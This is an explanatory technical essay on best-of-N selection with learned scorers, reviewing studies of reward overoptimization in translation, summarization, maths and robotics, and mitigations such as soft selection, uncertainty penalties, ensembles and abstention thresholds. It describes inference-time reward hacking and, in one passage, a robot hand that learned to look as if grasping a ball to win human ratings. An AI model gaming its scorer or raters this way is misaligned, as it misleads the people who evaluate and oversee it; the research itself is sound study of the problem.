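Even a useless scorer gives its own choices high scores, so a developer needs another way to grade those choices. A second scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the jointly normal model, the apparent gain on the second scorer is the correlation between the two scorers times the expected maximum. Suppose there are 16 candidates, and the scorers each correlate 0.3 with quality and 0.75 with each other. The apparent gain is then 1.33 standard deviations, while quality rises by only 0.53.

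Machine translation is a good place to test this, because researchers often use metrics trained on human ratings both to choose translations and to evaluate them. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage and used various metrics to choose one. Some metrics, such as MetricX-QE, need only the original and the translation. Others compare a translation with a correct one, so they used the other candidates as stand-ins for the correct translation and chose the candidate with the best average score against them.

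The table compares MetricX-QE's choices with the model's default translation, which it writes by always taking the most probable next word.

| Metric | Default translation | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL (higher is better) | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| chrF (higher is better) | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The first three metrics, which are neural networks trained on human ratings, give higher scores to the chosen translations. Only chrF, which counts the letter sequences that a translation shares with a human one, does not.

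Kovacs and colleagues then asked people to mark errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. The same person judged every translation of a passage. Translations chosen with a single metric were not generally better than the default, and in four cases they were significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese to English and MetricX-QE for English to Malayalam. People rated MetricX-QE's choices as worse than the default, although six other neural metrics scored them as better. Combining the rankings of several metrics produced significantly better translations than the default.

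In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL chose a fluent translation in which the seller says the item is not in stock. The default translation was slightly awkward but accurate.

Earlier studies had found that choosing with a single metric improved translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency and style, and that newer models already write fluently by default. If so, a scorer that helped an older model can stop helping when a developer switches to a better one. The human evaluation covered only one model and had one rater per translation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

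Later work found the same problem with other models. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied a translation system that used the metric COMET to choose its output. In a 2024 competition, the system ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. Judge models have this bias too. When the judge model Prometheus 2 chose among translations from Chinese to English, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET's score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

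Pombal and colleagues tried to correct the inflated scores. They estimated how COMET scores relate to other metrics' scores on translations that were not chosen using COMET. For the system that used COMET, they then replaced the real COMET score with one predicted from the other metrics. The correction barely changed agreement with human rankings, which went from 0.8277 to 0.8278 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching to XCOMET or MetricX didn't help either, giving about 0.82. The best of 18 versions of the correction reached 0.87, but picking it on the same test data probably exaggerates the benefit.

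A more dependable check is to ask people whether they prefer the scorer's choice or a fresh answer from the same model, without revealing which is which. If the scorer's within-request correlation with their judgements is 0.27 and it chooses from four candidates, the jointly normal model predicts that they will prefer its choice about 58% of the time. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, just enough to distinguish this result from chance. Measuring recovery takes more work. In Landesberg's data, reference ratings for about 500 requests gave an estimated recovery of 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 29%.

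## Can choosing from more candidates make the choice worse?

Choosing from more candidates can make the choice worse with some scorers. Every extra candidate helps a little if the scorer's errors are no worse among the top scores than elsewhere, as the formula for the expected gain assumes. Even then, the winning score, like the human ceiling, is usually too high, because candidates whose scores are too high are more likely to win. The winner is still better than a random pick, but by less than its score suggests. Adding candidates starts to lower the winner's true quality when the outputs with the very highest scores are worse than those with somewhat lower scores. This is most likely when the top-scoring outputs are unlike any that people rated.

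### Lucky errors

Suppose an email's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one grade point. The highest score among 16 emails is then 2.5 points above the mean on average. Half of that lead comes from error, so the winner's true quality is 1.25 points above the mean. With 256 emails, the highest score is 4.0 points above the mean, and the winner's true quality is 2.0 points above it.

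*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

Choosing from more candidates inflates the winner's score more, but it also improves the choice. The harm comes from treating that score as the winner's true quality. If the average email has a quality of 6.5 and the winner of 16 scores 9.0, the winner's expected quality is 7.75. Halving every score's distance from the mean would correct this without changing which email wins.

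### Rare large errors

Now suppose that one email in 100 cites an impressive-sounding law that doesn't exist, and that the scorer ranks these emails above every ordinary one, even though their true quality is one standard deviation below the ordinary average. Among ordinary emails, scores correlate with quality at 0.5.

| Candidates (N) | Chance that at least one cites the false law | Expected quality of the chosen email, in standard deviations |
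|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.01 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.46 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.60 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.14 |
| 256 | 92% | −0.82 |

The choice is best with about 13 candidates, and with 256 it is much worse than a random pick. A test of ranking accuracy would barely show the problem, because the false-law emails only lower the share of correctly ordered pairs from 66.7% to 65.7%.

*Whether or Where?* explains why measures based on averages miss such faults. With 64 candidates, nearly half of all choices come from the top 1% of the scores, and that 1% hardly affects an average. A fault confined to the top 0.1% does little damage until the number of candidates approaches 1,000. A test with 32 candidates therefore can't show that choosing from 1,000 is safe.

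### Light and heavy tails

Whether an extreme score indicates a good email depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose half of all emails are good, with a quality of 1, and half are poor, with a quality of 0. The score is again quality plus a random error. The table shows the chance that an email with a given score is good, for three common distributions of the error.

| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 5 | Score of 10 |
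|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% |

A good email scores 10 only if the error is 9, and a poor one only if the error is 10. Under the normal distribution, which has light tails, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so an email that scores 10 is almost certainly good. Under the heavy-tailed t distribution, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so a score of 10 is only weak evidence that the email is good. Under the Laplace distribution, the ratio is between these two and stays the same however high the score.

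*Whether or Where?* proves a general version of this for errors that are unrelated to quality. As N grows, the chosen answer's quality approaches the best possible if the errors are normally distributed, levels off above the average if they follow a Laplace distribution, and eventually falls back to that of a random pick if they are heavy-tailed.

The chosen output can be worse than a random one if bad outputs also have larger scoring errors, as the false-law emails do, even when the errors are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that quality can fall with normally distributed scores when the scores of wrong answers vary widely. Suppose right answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A right answer outscores a wrong one 67%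 of the time. But a wrong answer is about 200 times as likely as a right one to score above 5, so the top-scoring answer is likely to be wrong when there are many candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues give conditions under which true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. Besides the familiar rise and fall, quality could fall throughout, or fall and then recover. *Whether or Where?* allows more changes of direction, but no more than there are in the curve that relates an answer's quality to the rank of its score.

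*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that penalizing divergence from the original model does not protect training against heavy-tailed errors. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that best-of-N avoids the most severe form of this failure for a broad class of reward distributions, partly because the highest of N scores rises only slowly with N.

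### Early tests with people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, provided some of the first evidence from human judges. The researchers trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They then used an early reward model to train several versions of a summary-writing model, optimizing some gently and others aggressively for the reward model's scores, and asked people to compare the results with summaries written by the original posters.

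Light training improved the summaries. With stronger training, people liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually, the model gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less. The strongest training produced long, poor summaries full of quirks, though they still roughly conveyed the main point of the post.

This fall came from training, but Stiennon and colleagues also tested selection, choosing from up to 2,048 summaries with several scorers. One was ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. When ROUGE made the choice, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with a reward model, and it also seemed to deteriorate much faster. When selection and training reached the same average reward score, people judged the summaries about equally good, even though training had moved the output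 further from the original model's.

### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall takes too many judgements to buy from people, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. A small model then chose the answer it scored highest out of N, and the large model scored that choice.

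As N grew, the small model's scores kept rising, while the large model's grades rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the grades followed a simple curve:

R = d(a − bd)

Here R is the gain over a random answer, and d is the square root of the divergence, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N. The constants a and b depend on the scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

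With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is d − 0.25d². It peaks at d = 2, where its slope, 1 − 0.5d, is zero. That is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 candidates.

| Candidates (N) | d | Gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, a developer has little reason to go near the peak. Sixteen candidates give 90% of the maximum gain, and using 1,000 loses only 5% of it. But the position of the peak is extremely sensitive to b. Doubling b to 0.5 would move the peak to about 6 candidates, and halving it to 0.125 would move it to about 24 million.

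Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to the two effects. Lucky errors reduce the constant a, because part of each rise in the score is luck. Normally distributed errors that are unrelated to quality could not make quality fall, so something else must explain b. They suspect the main cause is that selection picks outputs unlike those the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a scorer may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps.

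### More ratings and larger scorers

Larger scorers raised the peak, and b shrank smoothly as scorer size increased. More ratings also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, scorers of every size did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the choices substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not improve them at all.

Using a larger model to write the answers did not change the risk much. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers to begin with and so gained less from selection, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Because they compared only two models, this is weak evidence about today's far larger ones.

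Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of the number of stored ratings more precisely. They trained scorers on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each to choose from up to 8,192 answers. For each scorer, they recorded the largest gain it achieved at any number of answers. This peak gain grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

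By their formula, going from 600 to about 13,400 comparisons brings 54% of the improvement that going to 300,000 would bring. This pattern of diminishing returns held for scorers of three sizes, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. Their theory also implies that the number of candidates, N, should grow with the number of relevant comparisons in the store.

### What the stand-in leaves out

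In that study too, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the raters. Such a model is cheap and perfectly consistent, but if it makes the same mistakes as the scorer, the measured fall will be too small. It may also be least reliable at very large N, because it too is then grading unusual answers.

The design also doesn't measure errors in human judgement. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. People gave this behaviour good ratings, so a scorer that predicted their ratings perfectly would have scored it highly too.

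No test with people traces the whole curve as precisely. WebGPT and the translation study by Kovacs and colleagues both used human judges, but neither varied the number of candidates in that evaluation, so neither shows where quality peaked.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used real ratings to forecast the start of the curve. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. From 30% of the items, they estimated how closely a scorer followed human judgement and whether the benefit was already levelling off. In the notation above, their forecast is

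gain = Ad + Bd²

which has the same shape as the curve from Gao and colleagues when B is negative. The forecasts were more accurate on the remaining 70% of items than forecasts that left out the second term. But Choi and colleagues tested them only up to a divergence of 0.10 nats, and merely choosing the better of two answers gives 0.19. Their results support a curve of this shape near its start, and they warn against reading a negative B as a prediction that quality will eventually fall.

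### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use problems with a known answer, so that a program can check the choice. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers per problem and used OASST, an open reward model, to choose one. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder MATH-500 problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two small models from the *Skywork-Reward-V2* family.

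*Whether or Where?* reports more reassuring results. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote 256 answers to each problem in the same two mathematics sets, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear fall in the quality of its choices as the number of candidates grew.

When the scorers saw only the answer, without the question, one scorer's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked with 4 candidates and was 6 percentage points lower with 256. The drop was no longer clear when the input kept its usual layout with the question masked. This suggests that the unfamiliar format reduced accuracy more than the missing question did.

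*Whether or Where?* reports a wider test, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model with 32 answers per problem. Failures among the top scores were rare, and all were in code generation. These results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because the writers, scorers and largest N all differed. They mean that the choice doesn't necessarily get worse at the values of N most services would use, and that a developer has to test the particular scorer and writer together.

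A scorer can also miss the best candidate more often without making worse choices. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) points out that the chance of missing it grows with the number of candidates, since each extra one might get an undeserved high score. But the third-best of 64 emails may well be better than the best of four. The paper also reports that weaker scorers had more trouble with 16 to 64 candidates, while stronger ones continued to benefit.

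### Choosing a robot's movements

Choosing the wrong output can also cause physical harm. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each step, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress.

This scorer did not learn from human ratings. Khattar and colleagues deliberately gave the simulator one of three faults. Its object positions were wrong, typically by about 10 cm, its robot arm was too responsive, or its robot arm was not responsive enough. The robot worked in a second, accurate simulation. The table shows the results for all 60 tasks, averaged over the three faults.

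| Movements to choose from | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75, faulty simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Choosing with a faulty simulator still helped overall. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only a fifth of the possible reduction in broken safety rules.

Results on some tasks got worse with more candidates. In the hardest group of tasks near simulated human hands, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidate movements to 70% with 75, and the share of runs that broke a safety rule rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they show the effect strongly, and the soda result comes from only ten runs at each setting.

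The best evidence for the cause comes from decisions recorded with the position fault. Khattar and colleagues applied a rule that considers only movements the simulator predicts to be safe. The rule picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when choosing from 5 candidates and in 161 when choosing from 75. With more candidates, there were more chances for the simulator to wrongly predict that a dangerous movement was safe, and no rule that relies only on those predictions could catch the errors.

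Scorers trained on human preferences can fail in robotics too. Khattar and colleagues cite 2026 work by Bakshi and Bose in which using such a scorer to choose the best of N actions sometimes did worse than taking a single action.

### What inflated scores reward

Length is the best-documented bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. When an edit made the summary longer, the reward model favored it 89% of the time, as other people did. When an edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model favored it only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper's figures differ). The reward model detected most improvements but undervalued those that shortened the summary.

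The larger scorer also had stranger biases. It rated a post's title written twice higher than the same title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for a smaller version. But the smaller version rated summaries higher with a needless "What should I do?" at the end 66% of the time, compared with 25% for the larger one. Increasing a scorer's size can therefore weaken one bias and strengthen another.

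The preference for length persists in newer work, including the *LitBench* scorer trained without a correction for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied models trained directly on stored preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. Smaller models relied more on length, and correcting for length did not stop quality from falling under strong training. Even after one known bias is removed, the remaining biases may determine which output is chosen.

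Confident tone is harder to measure. In lecture slides on training with human feedback, Lambert describes wordy, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. In Email D, for example, the firm tone makes a false deadline sound well researched.

Scorers can similarly learn to reward agreement with the user. Suppose a tenant wrongly writes that landlords must repair boilers within three days. Raters who don't check may prefer an email that repeats the claim to one that corrects it, and a scorer trained on their ratings would learn the same preference. A developer can test for this with the method Stiennon and colleagues used for length, by writing pairs of emails that differ only in whether they accept the user's claim and comparing their scores.

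## How can selection guard against misleading scores?

The simplest protection is to produce fewer candidates. In the false-law example, choices got worse beyond about 13 emails, so a service could stop there. But it would have to know where quality peaks, and a smaller pool contains fewer good emails. Developers have therefore looked for ways to keep a large pool but rely less on its highest scores.

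### Choosing less strictly

Soft best-of-N draws a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance. The probability of drawing a candidate with score s is proportional to exp(k × s), where k sets how strongly the draw favors high scores.

Suppose three emails score 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, and k is 2. The exponentials are 54.6, 36.6 and 2.7, which add up to 93.9, so their chances of being chosen are 58%, 39% and 3%. With k = 0, all three emails have the same chance. With k = 10, the top one has an 88% chance, and as k grows further the method approaches plain best-of-N.

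Soft selection helps only if the highest scores are often misleading. With k = 2, it would choose D from the four boiler emails 71% of the time, B 26% of the time, and one of the other two 3% of the time. The expected grade is 7.1, compared with 6.7 for always choosing D. No other value of k does noticeably better, and B, people's favourite, got 8.3. Soft selection makes a bad choice less likely but doesn't identify which email is bad, and it lowers the expected grade when the top-scoring email is the best.

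Khalaf and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing the strength of selection.

1. Collect a set of outputs with both the scorer's score and a measure of true quality for each.
2. Convert each score to a percentile u among the model's outputs.
3. For a given setting, compute the average true quality of the outputs the system would return. With plain best-of-N, an output at percentile u has a weight of N × u^(N−1).
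4. Find the setting at which selecting slightly harder no longer raises this average.

In soft best-of-N, the selection strength is right when scores and true quality are uncorrelated among the outputs the system would return. If the correlation is still positive, the system should select harder, and if it is negative, the system is selecting too hard.

The procedure needs measurements of true quality, which a service with stored ratings lacks for new outputs. Khalaf and colleagues point out that it needs them only once, for calibration, and that a judge model or an expensive reward model could supply them. But the tuned setting then protects only against errors that the judge or reward model doesn't share. For the boiler emails, somebody would have to look up the legal deadlines. The measurements also have to cover the top 1% of scores, where many of the choices from a large pool fall, and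 a random sample of 1,000 outputs includes only about ten in that range.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues scored 60,000 answers to a single request so that the scores matched true quality except at the top, where higher scores meant lower quality. With around 50 or more candidates, soft selection at the tuned strength achieved about 10% higher quality than plain best-of-N, even when this fault affected only the top 5% of answers.

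A more realistic test, modeled on work by Gao and colleagues, used small reward models as scorers and a larger one in place of people. Where quality rose and then fell under plain best-of-N, tuned soft selection reached the same peak without the fall. For some small models, scores were negatively related to true quality throughout, and the best selection strength was zero, which means choosing at random.

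Matching the peak of plain best-of-N is a modest achievement, because a developer with the same measurements could find the best N and generate fewer answers. Yu and colleagues also consider the improvement limited, and suggest that plain best-of-N already stays fairly close to the model's usual output, since its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) note in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that earlier work found best-of-N to give a nearly optimal trade-off between score and divergence, but that its success depends critically on the scorer.

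Khalaf and colleagues also propose varying the number of candidates at random. Their method draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs plain best-of-N with that many candidates. It has only one setting to tune, and in their calculations its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest that could achieve the same average score.

### Marking down unfamiliar outputs

Soft selection treats every high score with the same suspicion. Pessimism lowers a score only where there is reason to think the scorer is unsure:

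adjusted score = score − λ × uncertainty

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and the system returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score. Uncertainty is hard to measure because a reward model returns a number for any text, however strange.

Yu and colleagues' method, called caution, measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They trained a second, smaller network on ordinary answers from the model that would write the candidates, teaching it to predict the reward model's internal values for each answer. The smaller network predicts well for answers like the ones it trained on and badly for others, so they used its squared error to measure uncertainty. Training it requires only requests and generated answers, with no new ratings.

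They tested caution with the same Llama model and OASST reward model that had shown large drops in accuracy. They trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K training problems, so the other two problem sets were outside its training data. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the answer chosen from 512 candidates was correct.

| Problems | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
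|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combined method's accuracy still fell after peaking at 82.6%, but with 512 candidates it was only 1.5 points below that peak, compared with a drop of nearly 8 points for the reward model.

On the two harder sets, the reward model's scores made the system's choices worse. Caution limited the damage, but the system did best when it ignored the scores and chose the most familiar answer. A developer who sees this pattern should replace the reward model or stop using it for that kind of task.

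In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A short, correct answer to another problem rose from 976th to first. Only the short answer followed the required format for the final line, so some of the improvement may come from choosing answers in the usual format. That would help less with letters or stories.

The penalty's weight matters but doesn't need precise tuning. On a scale from 0 (score only) to 1 (penalty only), weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80 to 81% accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates, while a weight of 0.2 gave 72.5%. Making the small network better at its prediction task reduced accuracy, because it then predicted the values of strange answers too. Running caution takes about as much compute as running the reward model a second time.

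Caution assumes that scorers misjudge unfamiliar answers. Email D might escape the penalty because a firm letter citing a deadline can look ordinary even when the deadline is false. An unusually good email could also lose points for being unusual. All three sets of problems had answers that a program could check, so the effect on matters of taste is unknown.

### Asking several scorers

An older way to measure uncertainty is to train several scorers and see where they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same choices, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

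There are several ways to combine the scores. Suppose five scorers give B 1.5, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.2, and give D 2.6, 2.4, −0.4, 2.5 and 2.4.

| Rule | Email B | Email D |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.40 | 1.90 |
| Lowest score | 1.20 | −0.40 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.39 | 1.24 |

The average still selects D because its four high scores outweigh the low one. The other two rules select B. Taking the lowest score requires no tuning, but a single scorer that wrongly scores a good email too low can rule it out. The variance rule is less severe but requires setting a penalty.

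Coste and colleagues also used a larger reward model in place of people. They saw no fall in quality with the lowest-score or variance rule, even when choosing from up to 12,500 answers. Final quality was about 30% higher than with a single scorer. When they reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between raters, the gain was about 75%, but quality under the average rule fell when there were many answers to choose from.

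Reversing labels at random is a favourable test for an ensemble because random mistakes affect each scorer somewhat differently, so the scores diverge where they are wrong. Real raters often make the same mistake. If most of them trusted letters that cite the law, all five scorers would learn to score such letters highly, including D. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports from the same study that ensembles help more when their members are pretrained separately, which is far more expensive than repeating the last stage of training.

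Running five full scorers also takes five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* proposes sharing one language model between all the scorers, giving each its own final layer, and taking the lowest score. This takes little more compute than a single scorer, but scorers that share nearly all their parameters may be more likely to make the same mistakes.

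Caution and ensembles detect different problems. An ensemble can show that the ratings don't settle how good an answer is, even when the answer looks ordinary, while caution can flag a strange answer that every reward model in the ensemble rates highly. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't show which method works better. Caution would be easier to add to a service with one ready-made reward model, because an ensemble requires training or obtaining more.

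### Returning nothing

All of these methods return one of the candidates even if every candidate is bad. A system with an acceptance threshold can decline to answer, write more candidates, or hand the request to a person.

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* with GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answered questions using quotations from web pages. GopherCite wrote up to 64 answers and selected the one that a reward model scored highest. If that score was below a fixed threshold, it replied "I don't know".

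Human raters checked whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. When the system answered every question, 80% of its answers to factual questions and 67% of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation passed. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, these rates rose to about 90% and 80%.

Declining to answer some questions also withholds good answers. The system would have given 80 good answers if it had answered all 100 factual questions. Answering only 70 of them with 90% success gives 63 good answers, so the 30 it declined would have included 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. For explanations, the same calculation gives 11 good and 19 bad. Declining is worthwhile if a bad answer does considerably more harm than no answer, as a false legal deadline might.

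A fixed threshold worked, which is a little surprising because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable across requests. The additional training of GopherCite's reward model probably helped. Besides learning which answer people preferred in 33,242 rated pairs, the model learned whether each answer was both plausible and supported. Judgements of plausibility and support apply to a single answer, so they can give the scores a common standard across questions.

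Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build such a standard into the reward model directly. Raters see two outputs and can choose either one or reject both. The model gives rejection a fixed score of 0, so the probability that a rater chooses output A is

exp(s_A) / (1 + exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

If A scores 1.0 and B scores −0.5, the rater chooses A 63% of the time, chooses B 14% of the time, and rejects both 23% of the time. A score above 0 means a typical rater would prefer the output to nothing. The score is relative to rejection for that particular request, so it takes into account that raters may expect more of a legal letter than of a birthday greeting. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, discarded cases in which their annotators rejected both answers.

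A threshold of 0 is not strict enough when there are many candidates. Suppose a request is so hard that nearly every answer is bad, and the scorer correctly gives 98% of answers a score below 0. A single answer then has a 2% chance of passing, but with 32 candidates the chance that at least one passes is 48%. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of candidates grows. To keep that chance at 2% with 32 candidates, the threshold must be high enough that only about one in 1,600 answers to such a request passes.

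In the main test, the system wrote 16 candidates and returned the best one if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise, it wrote 16 more and raised the threshold to 0.748. This method accepted 63 bad outputs, compared with 210 for plain best-of-32, and the share of accepted outputs that were good rose from 88.0% to 94.3%. If the counts and percentages cover the same outputs, it also accepted about a third fewer good outputs.

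If speed matters more, a service can leave the threshold at 0 and stop at the first batch with an acceptable candidate. In the test, this cut the average time by over 22%, but it removes most of the protection against bad outputs.

In this experiment, a very small language model continued film reviews, and a program that detects positive and negative sentiment scored the continuations. Rho and Lee treated these scores as the true quality and added random noise to them to simulate human raters. The results support the arithmetic of the thresholds, but they don't show that real raters would reject outputs consistently enough to train a good scorer.

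A threshold also can't catch an output that the scorer badly overrates. The false-law emails outscore every ordinary email, so they would pass any threshold that an ordinary email can pass. Rho and Lee's calibration has a similar weakness because it uses the reward model to identify hard requests. If bad answers to a request get high scores, the calibration classifies the request as easy.

### Is plain best-of-N good enough?

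In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue that plain best-of-N doesn't use all the information in the scores. They assume that scores and true quality are on the same scale, and that the scores' average squared error over the model's ordinary answers is small. They then examine how far the chosen answer's expected quality can fall below what a better writer would achieve.

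Two risks pull in opposite directions. With few candidates, the system may not write a good answer at all, and this risk shrinks as N grows. With many, it may choose an answer that the scorer overrates. Selection makes any answer at most N times as likely to reach the user, so the average squared error among chosen answers can be up to N times the ordinary average. If ε is the square root of that ordinary average, the loss from misleading scores can therefore be as large as about

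√N × ε

If quality is scored from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the theorem limits the loss to 0.2 with 16 candidates and 0.5 with 100. With 400 candidates, the limit is 1, which is the largest loss possible on this scale, so the theorem no longer rules out any loss.

Huang and colleagues prove that losses do grow like this in some cases. They also prove that best-of-N can fall short of what is possible even with the best choice of N. If the scorer's error becomes 1,000 times smaller, the worst-case loss of best-of-N becomes only 100 times smaller, while a better rule's loss becomes 1,000 times smaller. Best-of-N falls short because N controls both how widely the system searches and how much it relies on the scorer.

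Their own rule ignores answers below a cutoff and gives each remaining answer a chance of being chosen proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. For the scores 2.0, 1.8 and 0.5, a cutoff of 1.0 gives chances of 56%, 44% and 0%. A separate setting determines the cutoff, and for any fixed setting the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. Above the cutoff, chances rise linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as in soft best-of-N, where one very high score can dominate.

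In experiments with up to 8,192 candidates, the rule helped most when the reward model was weak. When OASST scored answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini, plain best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%. With the largest of the four reward models, plain best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the new rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

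Sriraman and Block reach a different conclusion. (Adam Block is also an author of the paper they answer and of the paper on caution.) They note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did better in practice than the more complicated rule, and they attribute the disagreement to two assumptions.

Huang and colleagues measure success by expected quality, while Sriraman and Block measure it by win rate. In the earlier proofs, best-of-N fails in cases involving rare answers whose scores are very far from their true quality. Such an answer can greatly reduce average quality, but it counts as only one loss in a win rate, however bad it is.

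The other assumption concerns how to measure the scorer's error. Doubling every score changes the squared error, even though best-of-N would make the same choices. Sriraman and Block instead count how often the scorer and the true ranking disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. With these two changes, best-of-N with the right N comes close to the best possible win rate.

The pairwise error fits reward models better, since most of them learn from choices between two answers and their scores have no natural scale. Squared error is more reasonable for a scorer trained to predict grades. The better measure of success depends on the service. A chatbot company that compares versions by asking users which answer they prefer is already using win rates. For the tenant, a false deadline may be much worse than a clumsy sentence, but a win rate counts both as losses. Win rates have the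 same problem for robots, where breaking a safety rule matters more than moving slowly. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and in both papers, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

Neither theory gives a safe number of candidates for a real scorer. In Sriraman and Block's analysis, the harm from misleading scores can be as large as the pairwise error multiplied by the number of candidates. A scorer that orders 75% of pairs correctly has an error of 25%, so the analysis guarantees nothing with four or more candidates. Real scorers often do much better because their mistakes don't follow the worst-case pattern. Both papers also assume that the scorer's error is small on answers from the current model, which may not be true if people rated an older model's answers.

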